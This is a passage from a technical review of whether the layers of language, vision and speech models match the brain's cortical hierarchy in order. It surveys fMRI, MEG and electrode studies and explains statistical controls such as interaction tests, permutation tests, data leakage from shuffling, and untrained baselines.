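| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Any stack of layers produces an order in time, even without training | Raugel and colleagues found no such order in untrained models |
| Early and late layers predict activity only because they resemble the best middle layer | Goldstein and colleagues removed the overlap with layer 22, and the order in the inferior frontal gyrus remained |
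| The order comes only from predictable words | Raugel and colleagues found temporal scores of 0.92 for the most predictable quarter of words and 0.83 for the least |
| One patient is responsible for the relation between performance and hierarchy alignment | Mischler and colleagues found it separately in odd- and even-numbered patients |
| Deep layers and late brain activity both carry more context | None of these studies excludes it |
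| Relations between neighbouring words create the order | Goldstein and colleagues exclude only a straight-line blend of two words |

If shared context explains the match in timing, the two systems would still be similar in what they represent, but the brain could reach those representations by quite different steps.

### Patients and electrode coverage

Doctors place electrodes according to medical need, which leaves gaps in the evidence. Only seven of the nine patients in Goldstein and colleagues' study had electrodes in the four regions it examined. The highest lag-layer correlation, in the temporal pole, is based on six electrodes, and no electrodes covered the posterior superior temporal sulcus. Of the 1,339 electrodes, 1,106 were on the left side of the brain.

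All four regions lie on the outer side of the temporal and frontal lobes. They cover part of the route from auditory cortex to the language network, but not the inner surfaces of the brain, where large parts of the default mode network lie. The results therefore provide little evidence about the far end of the principal gradient.

Epilepsy can also change how the brain organises language. Goldstein and colleagues reduced this risk by confirming that patients had language in the left hemisphere and could name pictures and objects normally. Raugel and colleagues avoided it by using healthy listeners. They found a similar order in all three, but three people are too few to show how much the order varies.

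## Image and speech models compared with sensory cortex

Language models are poorly suited to testing whether shallow layers match sensory cortex because their input is text. Image and speech models start from pixels or sound, much as the senses start from light or sound. In vision transformers, shallow layers match early visual cortex best, and regions further forward in the brain tend to match deeper layers. But this trend is loose, and a model trained directly on brain recordings can predict visual areas just as well without its layers following this order. Speech models provide less evidence about whether the order of layers matches the order of brain regions.

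### Why the input matters

When a person looks at a photograph of a dog on a beach, V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds to edges and contrast at particular places in the picture, and later areas respond more to what the picture shows. An image transformer receives the same photograph as patches of colour values, so it also has to identify the dog from edges and colours. A language model given the caption "A dog runs along a beach" does not have to do this, because the word "dog" already identifies the animal. The caption leaves out the angle of the dog's legs and the brightness of the sand, so no layer of the language model, even the first, can represent them.

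Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, call this an input mismatch. Because of this mismatch, the failure of a language model's shallow layers to match visual cortex is not evidence against a match between layer order and the cortical hierarchy. It also makes successful predictions harder to interpret, such as a text model's predictions of activity in auditory cortex.

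Studies that show people single photographs can test whether representations become more abstract along the hierarchy, but not whether they span longer periods of time, because a photograph has no earlier context. Looking at each photograph for a few seconds probably also engages the default mode network less than following a story does. Image models are therefore a better test of the sensory end of the cortical hierarchy than of the higher-order end.

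### The first results, from convolutional networks

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared many different layered networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. This area is the highest in the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects. The better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses.

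Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, tested whether the order of layers in an eight-layer convolutional network matches the order of visual areas in the human brain. They used fMRI recordings of one person looking at 1,870 greyscale photographs. For each voxel at the back of the brain, they fitted one encoding model per layer and assigned the voxel to the layer whose model had the smallest error. The average assigned layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects.

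These averages rise in the expected order, but noise could account for some of the rise. If noise alone determined each voxel's best layer, the average over eight layers would be 4.5. The average for voxels with a weak signal therefore tends to move towards 4.5, and the signal was weaker in the voxels assigned to deeper layers. Prediction accuracy was 0.51 in V1 and 0.30 in the lateral occipital complex. But noise would not explain why the voxels assigned to each layer formed orderly clusters across the cortex, so some of the gradient is probably real.

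Whether a network's layers follow the order of visual areas depends on what the network is trained to do as well as on its architecture. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same design but different training. V4 usually matched a deeper layer than V1, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points.

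### Two routes through visual cortex

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla looked for the same order in transformers. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI recordings from eight people. Each person saw thousands of photographs for three seconds each and reported whether they had seen each one before. The researchers divided the cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere and used representational similarity analysis to compare each region with every layer of 17 vision transformers. They also compared the regions with 14 language models, which received a written caption for each photograph.

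Three groups of regions responded most consistently across people:

| Regions | Main difference between images there | Best-matching layers of vision transformers | Language models given captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1–V4) | No clear grouping by type of scene | Shallowest | Match near zero or negative |
| Ventromedial temporal cortex | Wide scenes versus single objects | Broad match at many depths | Match near zero or negative |
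| Lateral occipitotemporal cortex | Presence or absence of people and animals | Deepest | Match rises quickly, then levels off |

On a map of the whole cortex, the best-matching layer of the vision transformers became deeper from the back of the brain towards the front, including some prefrontal regions. For a model with $L$ layers numbered from 0, the researchers measured the depth of the best layer $\ell^*$ as

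$$d^*=\frac{\ell^*}{L-1}$$

and averaged this over scanning sessions and models. If layer 3 of a 12-layer model is best, the depth is 3/11, or 0.27. As in Güçlü and van Gerven's study, noise pulls the average towards the middle, here 0.5. A middling depth can mean that a region prefers middle layers, that it matches many layers about equally well, or that its signal is poor. The two extremes are more convincing. Early visual cortex peaked in the shallowest layers, and the match with lateral regions rose steadily to the deepest ones, which noise alone would not produce.

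The language models showed no comparable gradient. They matched the lateral regions even better than the vision transformers did, but the match was already present at the first layer. Across models, its strength at that layer almost completely predicted how strong it became later (r = 0.97). It also correlated with the match for the tokenizer's representation of the caption (r = 0.78). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the match reflects a rough list of what is in the scene, such as a person or a dog, rather than how a sentence combines its words.

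This result depends partly on the language models all being trained to predict the next token. Other studies found a match with ventral regions when they used models trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings. These models group descriptions of similar scenes together.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla measured how similarly each pair of regions arranged the images, always comparing regions in different people. The strongest links among the three groups of regions followed two routes from early visual cortex rather than a single line. One route led to the ventromedial regions, which are associated with the layout of scenes, and the other led to the lateral regions, which are associated with people and animals.

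A transformer has only one stack of layers, so their order cannot match both the lateral and ventromedial routes through visual cortex in the same way. Layer depth clearly separates the lateral regions from early visual cortex, but separates the ventromedial regions from it much less clearly. The lateral group also includes MT, a motion-processing area that receives direct input from V1. MT's match with deep layers is therefore unlikely to result from being many processing steps from the eye, and probably reflects which differences between images affect its responses.

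In the diagram of the two routes, the researchers drew arrows from regions that match shallower layers to regions that match deeper ones. These are therefore not separate evidence of order in the brain, and the researchers warn that the arrows do not show the direction of causation.

The lateral route also depends heavily on which pictures are shown. In the lateral regions, the main dimension shared across participants' responses separated images with people or animals from the rest. Removing the main shared dimension reduced agreement between participants by 30.4% in these regions, compared with only 8.0% in early visual cortex and 3.7% in the ventromedial regions. The two routes reappeared in a second dataset with four participants and similarly rich scenes, though the differences between layers were smaller. They did not reappear in a third dataset with three participants and pictures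 of single objects. A study that uses only pictures of objects could therefore miss much of the order beyond early visual cortex.

### The seven networks at two depths

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used Yeo and colleagues' seven networks, so their study comes closer to testing the general claim about sensory and higher-order networks. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The vision models included convolutional networks and hybrids as well as transformers, so the results are not specific to transformers. The language models again received captions.

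To compare a model with a brain region, the researchers used centred kernel alignment, a relative of representational similarity analysis. It starts with two tables, $K$ and $L$, that record how similar each pair of images is in the model and in the brain region. The score is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC measures how far two tables agree after their averages have been subtracted. The denominator rescales the result, so a table compared with itself scores 1.

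Shen and colleagues divided every model into eight equal segments of depth and compared the second with the sixth:

| | Depth 2/8 | Depth 6/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | Modest match with all seven networks, slightly better with the visual network | Much stronger match with the visual network, lower with the others |
| Language models | Strong match, especially with the limbic and default mode networks | More even across networks, still strong with the limbic and default mode networks |

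The vision models matched the visual network more strongly as they got deeper, whereas the simple version of the claim predicts a shift away from it and towards the frontoparietal or default mode network. The language models matched the default mode network from the first layer, which the claim does not predict either. The input mismatch may explain this second result, because a caption is already an abstract description before the first layer processes it.

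The vision result is compatible with the gradient that Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found. The visual network in this atlas contains many areas, from V1 to regions that respond to objects. If shallow layers match V1 and deeper layers match later visual areas, both matches fall within the same network. Averaging over the network hides the order that the 180-region map shows. Together, the two studies suggest an order mostly within the visual system, with much less evidence that it continues into the higher-order networks.

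Shen and colleagues also report that the match shifts from primary sensory to higher-order regions as "representational scale" increases. This scale is the kernel size, a setting of the similarity measure, so the shift does not show that the order of layers matches the order of cortical regions. A small kernel gives weight only to pairs of images with very similar patterns, while a large one also counts weaker similarities. As the kernel grew, the relative score of V1 fell the most, and scores rose in orbital frontal and temporal regions.

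The researchers interpret this as an organising principle that brains and models share. It is also a reason for caution about the method, because the regions that match a model best can change even when the model and layer stay the same. The signal in the orbital frontal cortex is weak, so its rising scores would be more convincing alongside a shuffled-image baseline.

### DINOv3 and the order of learning

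*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of a single type of vision transformer. Raugel also led the audiobook study of layer order and timing. For the vision study, the researchers trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. The versions differed in size, amount of training and type of training image.

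The researchers fitted encoding models to the fMRI recordings of the Natural Scenes Dataset and to MEG recordings of four other people viewing 22,500 photographs. The "spatial score" is the correlation, across brain locations, between the depth of the layer that best matches a location and that location's straight-line distance from V1. The "temporal score" compares a layer's depth with the time at which the layer best matches the MEG recordings.

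For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters and 40 layers, the spatial score was 0.38. Distance from V1 accounts for about 14% of the variation in which layer matches best, a real trend but far from a layer-by-layer match. As in Mischler and colleagues' study, straight-line distance is a coarse measure, and a better one might give a higher score. The layers follow a much clearer order in time, with a temporal score that the paper gives as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a figure caption.

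The trend extended beyond visual cortex to prefrontal regions, including Broca's area. DINOv3 predicted some of their activity, and its deepest layers tended to predict it best. These regions might respond to the names or meanings of the objects in a picture, or to the participants' memory task. The match shows that their activity varies with something the deep layers represent, but not what that is.

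The spatial and temporal scores were both negative in the untrained model, meaning that its deepest layers best predicted early, low-level responses, the reverse of the usual order. The usual order must therefore come from training, and it emerged quickly. The temporal score reached half its final value after about 0.7% of training, the overall brain score after about 2% and the spatial score after about 4%.

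Raugel and colleagues then measured this half time for each brain region separately. Brain scores for sensory regions such as V1 and V2 reached half of their final value early in training, while scores for prefrontal regions needed much more training. Across regions, half time correlated with distance from V1 (r = 0.91). Scores for brain responses soon after an image appeared also reached half of their final value earlier in training than scores for later responses (r = 0.84).

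A half time shows when the model acquires the information that predicts a region, not which layer holds it. In principle, a model could learn to predict V1 before prefrontal cortex and still predict both best from the same layer. The simplest interpretation of this order of learning is that edges and textures can be learned from relatively few images, while the properties that matter in higher regions require many more.

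The researchers also compare the order of learning with the development of the human brain. Regions with longer half times tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88) and to have thicker cortex (0.77), slower activity (0.71) and less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85). But all four properties change along the same path from sensory to association cortex, and anything else that changes along it would correlate with them too. The four correlations are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. All the brain recordings came from adults, and the analysis covered at most 15 regions.

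Comparing models trained on different images gives stronger evidence about causes, because only the training data changed. The researchers trained three copies of a 24-layer DINOv3 on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like on every measure during training, and the model trained on photographs ended with the highest spatial, temporal and brain scores. Some of the match between layer order and the cortical hierarchy can therefore be learned from images unlike those human vision develops with, but training on familiar kinds of scenes strengthens it.

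DINOv2, which is closely related to DINOv3, matched none of the seven networks in Chen and colleagues' comparison of graphs. This is another reason to doubt that position-only graphs show how a model responds to pictures.

### Several levels in one layer

In *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers*, Robinson, Conwell and Bonner (2024) found that information within a single layer can differ in how abstract it is, which makes a preferred layer less informative. They looked at layer normalisation, which rescales an embedding and then multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight. If a weight is close to zero, the next operation effectively ignores that number. About 45% of the weights were close to zero in the early layers of a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. In the language model Llama-2, the share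 was about 97%.

The ignored numbers stay in the residual stream, so one embedding can hold several kinds of information side by side. In the CLIP model, Robinson and colleagues separated three groups of dimensions, as they call the individual numbers:

- Dimensions that depend mainly on the position of a patch were highly similar to early visual cortex and less similar to the occipitotemporal cortex, which is later in the visual hierarchy.
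- Dimensions that the model ignores at the input were slightly more similar to occipitotemporal cortex than those in the next group.
- Dimensions driven mainly by the image started out similar to the pixels and gradually became less so, the usual progression with depth.

The first of these results looks odd because position vectors are the same for every image, so they can't be used to distinguish images. The match must come from picture information that these dimensions also carry, perhaps arranged by location as in V1. The study compared the model with only one person's brain, and the difference for the ignored dimensions was small. Still, it shows how a whole-layer score can change when the balance between groups shifts, even if no group goes from matching sensory areas to matching higher-order ones.

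High visual areas in the brain also retain low-level detail, such as the orientation of lines. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation can be decoded from macaque cortex all the way from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex. Some units in the top layers of convolutional networks also respond to it. A deep layer and a high visual area could therefore match partly because of this shared low-level detail.

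The last layers of a vision transformer may not be its most abstract. Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, measured how closely each layer's arrangement of 1,150 photographs matched the meaning of their captions. This measure rose fairly steadily with depth in ResNets, which are convolutional networks, but in some vision transformers it peaked in the later middle layers and then dropped. The measure also rose along the brain's visual hierarchy. The highest visual areas of the brain should therefore match a layer somewhat before the last in such transformers, as the default mode network might in language models.

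Chai, Cui and Wu (2026) found a similar drop with EEG in *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* They trained decoders to identify which of 200 images a person had seen, using the layers of eight vision encoders as targets. An intermediate layer gave the highest accuracy for every encoder, and the final layer was 4.2 to 23.5 percentage points lower. For CLIP, accuracy fell from 70.8% at the fourth layer to 47.3% at the last.

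Simple hand-made descriptions of edges, shapes and colours scored 76.4%, higher than either of those CLIP layers. Much of what EEG picks up is evidently low-level, and all 17 electrodes were at the back of the head, near visual cortex. The result shows which layers are easiest to decode from this signal, but it cannot show whether different brain regions match different layers.

The order also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* fed brain activity into a convolutional network, and even activity from V1, an early visual area, worked best when fed into a late layer.

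### Accurate prediction without a hierarchy

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, directly tested whether a network predicts activity in the visual cortex because the two share a hierarchical order. They trained networks to predict fMRI responses in V1 to V4 for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, without training them on any recognition task.

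One network had a single stack of layers for all four areas. The other had four separate branches, each trained independently to predict one area. In both, the prediction for a voxel could use every layer of its network or branch. The separate branches could therefore learn to use deeper layers for V4 than for V1 if accurate prediction required it.

The two designs predicted V1, V2 and V3 about equally well, and the separate branch did better for 68% of voxels in V4. St-Yves and colleagues then looked for three kinds of hierarchy:

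| Kind of hierarchy | Meaning | Single stack | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Higher areas need more processing steps | Yes | No |
| Entailment | A model of a higher area contains what is needed to predict the lower ones | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Integration | Higher areas combine information from a larger part of the picture | Yes | Yes |

To test the first kind, they measured how much of the predicted variance the bottom half of the layers could explain alone. In the single-stack networks, this share fell from roughly 60% in V1 to 30% in V4, the familiar pattern in which higher areas match deeper layers. In the separate branches, it was roughly 75% for V1 to V3 and above 90% for V4, so the branch for the highest of the four areas relied most on its shallow layers.

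The entailment test used a frozen network trained on one area and a new regression fitted to predict another. If V4 builds on V1, a network trained on V4 should also predict V1 well, but a network trained on V1 should do worse on V4. On an index from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (strict entailment), the single stack scored 0.9 and the separate branches scored 0.3.

St-Yves and colleagues suggest why a single stack produces an order anyway. Neurons in higher visual areas respond to a larger part of the image, and so do units in the deeper layers of a convolutional network. A network that predicts all four areas with one stack will therefore tend to predict V4 from deeper layers, whose units cover enough of the image. The order may then reflect how much of the image neurons in each area respond to rather than how many processing steps V4 needs.

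This explanation fits vision transformers less well, since their first layer can already use information from the whole image. The study did not test transformers and covered visual areas only up to V4, so its results cannot show whether the order from early visual cortex to the lateral or prefrontal regions has the same cause.

The result also does not show that visual cortex lacks a hierarchy. As St-Yves and colleagues point out, removing the V1 branch from the model would leave the other three branches working, while removing V1 from a brain would eliminate activity in V2 to V4. Their models explained between 37% and 78% of the variance that any model could explain, depending on the person and area, and the unexplained part might depend on a hierarchy. But the result does remove one argument for a match between the order of model layers and the order of visual areas. A model can predict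 visual areas well without going through the same steps as the brain, because models with and without those steps predict equally well.

The fMRI results are also not all independent. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, Shen, Raugel, Robinson, Opiełka and St-Yves all used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so their main findings rest largely on the same eight people.

### Speech models and auditory cortex

Speech transformers could be compared with the auditory system as image transformers are with the visual system. Unlike text models, they receive sound, so their shallow layers process the same kind of input as early auditory cortex. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech models represented acoustic properties in shallow layers and meaning in deeper ones. A plausible cortical order for these layers to match runs from auditory cortex to the language network and beyond.

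Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of WavLM, which learns by filling in masked stretches of speech, and the encoder of Whisper, which learns to transcribe speech. They gave the models overlapping 16-second audio clips and used each layer to predict the same fMRI recordings as in their language-model tests, along with electrode recordings from nine patients. Intermediate layers predicted the recordings best, as in language models.

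The explanation that works well for language models, a peak in intrinsic dimension, works less consistently here. These are the rank correlations between the intrinsic dimension of a layer and its brain score:

| Speech model | fMRI | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM base-plus | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| WavLM large | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Whisper large | 0.97 | 0.64 |

For the three speech models together, the correlation was 0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for the electrodes, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for the six language models. Three models are too few to show whether size, training or something else causes the difference.

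The brain scores are averages over all voxels or electrodes, so, as with language models, this middle-layer peak is not evidence that the layers follow the same order as the brain regions. For the electrodes, the researchers also used only the best of 128 time lags for each model, which removes any information about order in time. A test of order would need to find the best-matching layer for each region, with auditory cortex measured separately. With 16 seconds of sound, such a test could cover the steps from sounds to words and sentences, but not whole paragraphs.

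## Statistical controls for a claimed match of order

To test a claim that layers and brain regions follow the same order, researchers need to fix the order of the regions in advance, score how well every layer matches every region, check that the effect of layer depth on these scores differs between regions, and repeat the analysis with other people, stimuli and models. Without these steps, noise, overlap between layers and simple properties of the stimulus can produce a convincing but false order.

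### Designing the test

The order of brain regions has to be fixed before the comparison because there are often several to choose from. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 image-recognition networks with the visual cortex, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match of order and 0 for none. With the regions in the usual order from V1 upwards, four representative networks scored between 0.14 and 0.42. When the researchers divided the same cortex into five regions along the principal gradient, the average over all 29 networks was 0.04. The gradient describes the broad layout of the whole cortex but apparently not the finer order within visual areas.

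For people listening to stories, Kumar and colleagues put Heschl's gyrus at the bottom of the cortical hierarchy, six language regions above it, and three medial regions at the top. Only the order of these three levels is well supported.

The effect of depth also has to differ between regions. In the simplest case, with an early layer E, a late layer L, a sensory region S and a higher-order region H, the difference is

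$$D=(s_{H,L}-s_{H,E})-(s_{S,L}-s_{S,E})$$

where $s$ is the brain score. Statisticians call this an interaction. If the score falls from 0.14 to 0.10 in the sensory region and rises from 0.05 to 0.07 in the higher-order region, $D$ is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06.

A positive $D$ is not enough to show a match of order, because a difference in signal strength can also produce one. Suppose the score rises from 0.04 in the early layer to 0.06 in the late layer in the sensory region, and from 0.08 to 0.12 in the higher-order region. $D$ is then 0.02, but the late layer scores higher in both regions, and the higher-order region may just have twice the signal. A stronger signal can enlarge a difference between layers but cannot reverse it. The best evidence is therefore a crossover, where the early layer scores reliably higher in the sensory region and the late layer does in the higher-order region.

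With more layers and regions, the same idea gives

$$C=\sum_{r}\sum_{\ell}(q_r-\bar{q})(\ell-\bar{\ell})\,s_{r\ell}$$

where $q_r$ is the rank assigned to region $r$ in advance and $\ell$ is the layer number. Researchers can calculate $C$ for each person and test whether its average is above zero. This makes the person the unit of evidence. Thousands of voxels from one brain share much of their noise, so they are far from thousands of independent observations.

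Adding new listeners reduces the noise from individual brains, but it doesn't remove the peculiarities of the story. If the longest sentences happen to come at the most frightening moments, sentence length and fear will be linked in every listener, and separating their effects requires another story.

### The odds of a false order

If all layers predicted all regions equally well, noise alone would determine which layer scored highest in each region. Three regions have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so their best layers would fall in the predicted order one time in six. For five regions, the chance would be one in 120.

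These odds do not account for ties. With 12 layers, the best layers for three regions fall in strictly increasing order 12.7% of the time by chance, or 21.1% if ties count as agreement. For five regions, the figures are 0.3% and 1.8%.

Running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one will match the predicted order by chance. Across ten independent analyses, the probability of at least one chance match is 84% for three regions and 8% for five. Consistent replication makes chance a less likely explanation, because the probability that three independent data sets would all put three regions in the predicted order by chance is one in 216.

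Neighbouring regions usually share more noise than distant ones, which can make the predicted order much more likely to arise by chance. If all regions shared noise equally, every order would remain equally likely, apart from ties. But if the best layer moves up or down at random from each region to the next, five regions will fall in the predicted order one time in 16, because all four steps must go up. If noise produces a smooth slope from one end of the cortex to the other, the slope will run in the predicted direction half the time.

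### Why the best layer can mislead

Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so their scores tend to be close. If layers 5 to 10 score 0.100, 0.101, 0.102, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100, a change of 0.002 can move the peak by several layers. One remedy is to average the positions of the top few layers, as *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* did in addition to resampling preferred layers. Another is to choose the best layer using half of the recordings and check whether it still scores highest in the other half.

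Differences in signal quality can make two regions appear to prefer different layers even if their true preference is the same. Suppose layer 2 of 12 is best for both auditory and frontal cortex, but noise determines the best layer for 10% of auditory voxels and 50% of frontal ones. Since a random choice of layer averages 6.5, the average best layer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 2.45 in auditory cortex and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 4.25 in frontal cortex. Dividing by the noise ceiling does not solve this, because it rescales all the layers' scores in a region by the same factor and leaves the best layer unchanged. Researchers can instead compare voxels of similar signal quality, or add noise to the cleaner region until its signal quality matches the other's.

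Layers also differ in intrinsic dimension. More dimensions give the regression more information, but also more weights to estimate. A layer with 200 useful dimensions may predict a region with a clean signal better than a layer with 20 does, but predict a noisy region worse. Two regions that respond to the same content could then have different best layers. Reducing every layer to the same number of components helps control for this, and testing random features of matching dimension shows how high a score dimension alone can produce.

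A simulation can check for several of these problems at once. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which object in a set was the odd one out. They then generated artificial responses from each model and found that the best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced them. To test layers in the same way, researchers could generate artificial brain data from layer 4, add realistic noise and count how often layer 4 fit best in each region.

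### Slow drift and shuffled data

Some studies shuffle their scans before splitting them into training and test sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, this puts near-copies of the test scans in the training set. Nastase explains in *Open reviews* that this problem affects almost any data recorded over time.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this problem in three data sets used in Schrimpf and colleagues' influential 2021 comparison of 43 language models with the brain. In the main data set, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, with one fMRI response per sentence. Two groups read different passages, and the researchers analysed the two experiments separately.

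One comparison model contains no language. It gives each sentence its own column of numbers, then blurs the columns so that neighbouring sentences in a passage overlap. If sentence 2 is in the test set and sentences 1 and 3 are in the training set, the regression can predict the response to sentence 2 from the responses to its neighbours. But if the whole passage is in the test set, the regression has learned nothing about these columns and can predict only an average response.

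With shuffled data, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled data, but the middle layers scored highest when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. Layer scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Researchers could therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about preferred layers from the same recordings, depending on how they split the data.

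Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, confirmed this with three ways of combining a sentence's token vectors, finding correlations from −0.60 to −0.86. In the data set recorded with electrodes on the brain, the two sets of layer scores were moderately correlated (0.52 to 0.61).

How researchers combine tokens can also affect the results, so they should choose the method in advance. When Hadidi and colleagues used only a sentence's last token, models that read in one direction significantly outperformed bidirectional ones in 51.1% of comparisons. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens, the figure was below 10%.

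Of the 28 studies of other data sets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only Mischler and colleagues' study used shuffled data. Shuffling seems to do less harm with electrode recordings, which that study used, but its findings on layer order need to be replicated with continuous test data.

Holding out continuous stretches of data for testing doesn't remove signals that recur in every story. Hadidi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such signals in the first 100 seconds of stories. A regression trained on other stories could predict these signals from any feature that tracks time since the start, so that study excluded the first 100 seconds from its test data.

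### Simple features and untrained models

Feghhi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain when they held out whole passages. They added the features one group at a time:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for specific word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
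| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that GPT2-XL explains, which was only 3.2% and 3.7% of the total. Word meaning is not a trivial feature, so the high percentages do not make GPT2-XL's score an artefact. But they leave little of that variance for context to explain, and the build-up of context is a main reason to expect an order across layers.

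In all three data sets, Hadidi and colleagues found that position, word rate and, where they helped, static word vectors accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. The central result of the 2021 study also disappeared with continuous test data, as better next-word prediction no longer went with better brain scores among models that use context. However, the participants read short passages or isolated sentences, or listened to short stories with unusually complex grammar. Context may explain more with long, engaging stories and more data per person.

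Untrained models, whose weights are random, provide another baseline. Schrimpf and colleagues found that these models predicted brain activity surprisingly well and suggested that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues attributed this result to sentence length and position, which accounted for 98.4% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

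The untrained model encodes sentence length because the feed-forward network in its first layer turns random inputs that average zero into outputs with a slightly positive average. The researchers sum the token vectors in each sentence, so this small average accumulates and longer sentences get larger totals. The random position vectors also give sentences at the same place in different passages similar representations.

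An untrained model also has a best-matching layer. In the first experiment, it was the initial embedding in six of ten random versions, layer 1 in three and layer 19 in one. A sensory region that follows the pace of speech could therefore seem to match shallow layers best because simple features are easy to extract there. Comparing the results with those from an untrained copy of the same model would help to detect this.

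A model trained on something other than language is a stricter baseline. Parra tested three transformers trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as BERT fills in missing words. They showed no match with brain activity, so the general effects of training cannot explain why language models do.

Testing models with random weights would also be informative for Chen and colleagues' graphs, which the revised study already compares with random brain graphs. The revision replaced the borrowed position vectors in two Qwen models with alternatives, including shuffled and random vectors, and the heads' similarities to the seven brain networks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned weights mainly determine these similarities. But this check used only trained models, so it cannot separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

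Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied especially demanding controls to electrode and magnetoencephalography recordings. A model had to beat simple stimulus features and the best of eight kinds of control, including random features that drift at the same rate, time-shifted features and features with permuted layer labels. None of the 414 comparisons passed.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 35 of the comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain. The model also had to beat the best of eight controls, which is difficult: if all nine were equally good, it would come first only one time in nine. Jia's method can give positive results, since it detected an artificial signal and, in one data set, a match between repeated brain recordings. Jia did not use it to test whether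 layers follow a cortical order.

### Permuting layers and brain maps

Researchers can test order directly by keeping the brain scores and permuting the layer numbers, using the same permutation for every region. If the best layers in five regions are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11, a random renumbering has a 1 in 120 chance of keeping them in increasing order. The test shows whether depth fits the regions better than an arbitrary numbering would. It does not control for smoothness across the cortex, because the permutation destroys a slope whether it came from noise or from a real order.

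Permuting the brain map tests whether its smoothness alone could explain the match. The usual method projects the map of each region's best-matching layer onto a sphere, rotates it at random many times and compares each rotated map with the cortical order. Each rotation keeps neighbouring regions alike but breaks the map's alignment with the cortex. If the real map fits the order much better than nearly all the rotated ones, smoothness alone is unlikely to explain the match.

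The smoothness of a brain map can greatly change the result of a significance test. In Raugel and colleagues' study of DINOv3, the depth of the best layer had a correlation of 0.38 with distance from V1. Across thousands of independent voxels, a correlation at least this far from zero would almost never arise by chance, but if the map were so smooth that it contained only 20 independent patches, it would happen about 10% of the time.

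Dividing the explained variance between layers separates what each layer explains alone from what they share. Suppose an early layer explains 4.0% of the variance in a region's activity, a late layer explains 4.2%, and the two together explain 4.5%. The late layer alone explains 0.5 percentage points, the early layer alone explains 0.3, and they share 3.7. The region's "preference" for the late layer therefore reflects only a small part of what either layer explains. If the orders match, the early layer's unique share should be largest in sensory regions and the late layer's in higher-order ones.

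Combining layers can also make predictions worse through overfitting, which gives negative values for unique variance. Feghhi and colleagues handled a similar problem by using, for each voxel, the combination of features that predicted it best.

### The brain hierarchy score

Nonaka and colleagues' brain hierarchy score condenses an order match into one number. They numbered the visual regions from 1 for V1 to 4 for V4, with 5 for the higher visual cortex. For each unit in a network, they found the region whose fMRI activity best predicted the unit's responses to pictures. The score is the rank correlation between the units' layers and their best regions:

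$$BH=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar{f})(g_i-\bar{g})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar{f})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar{g})^2}}$$

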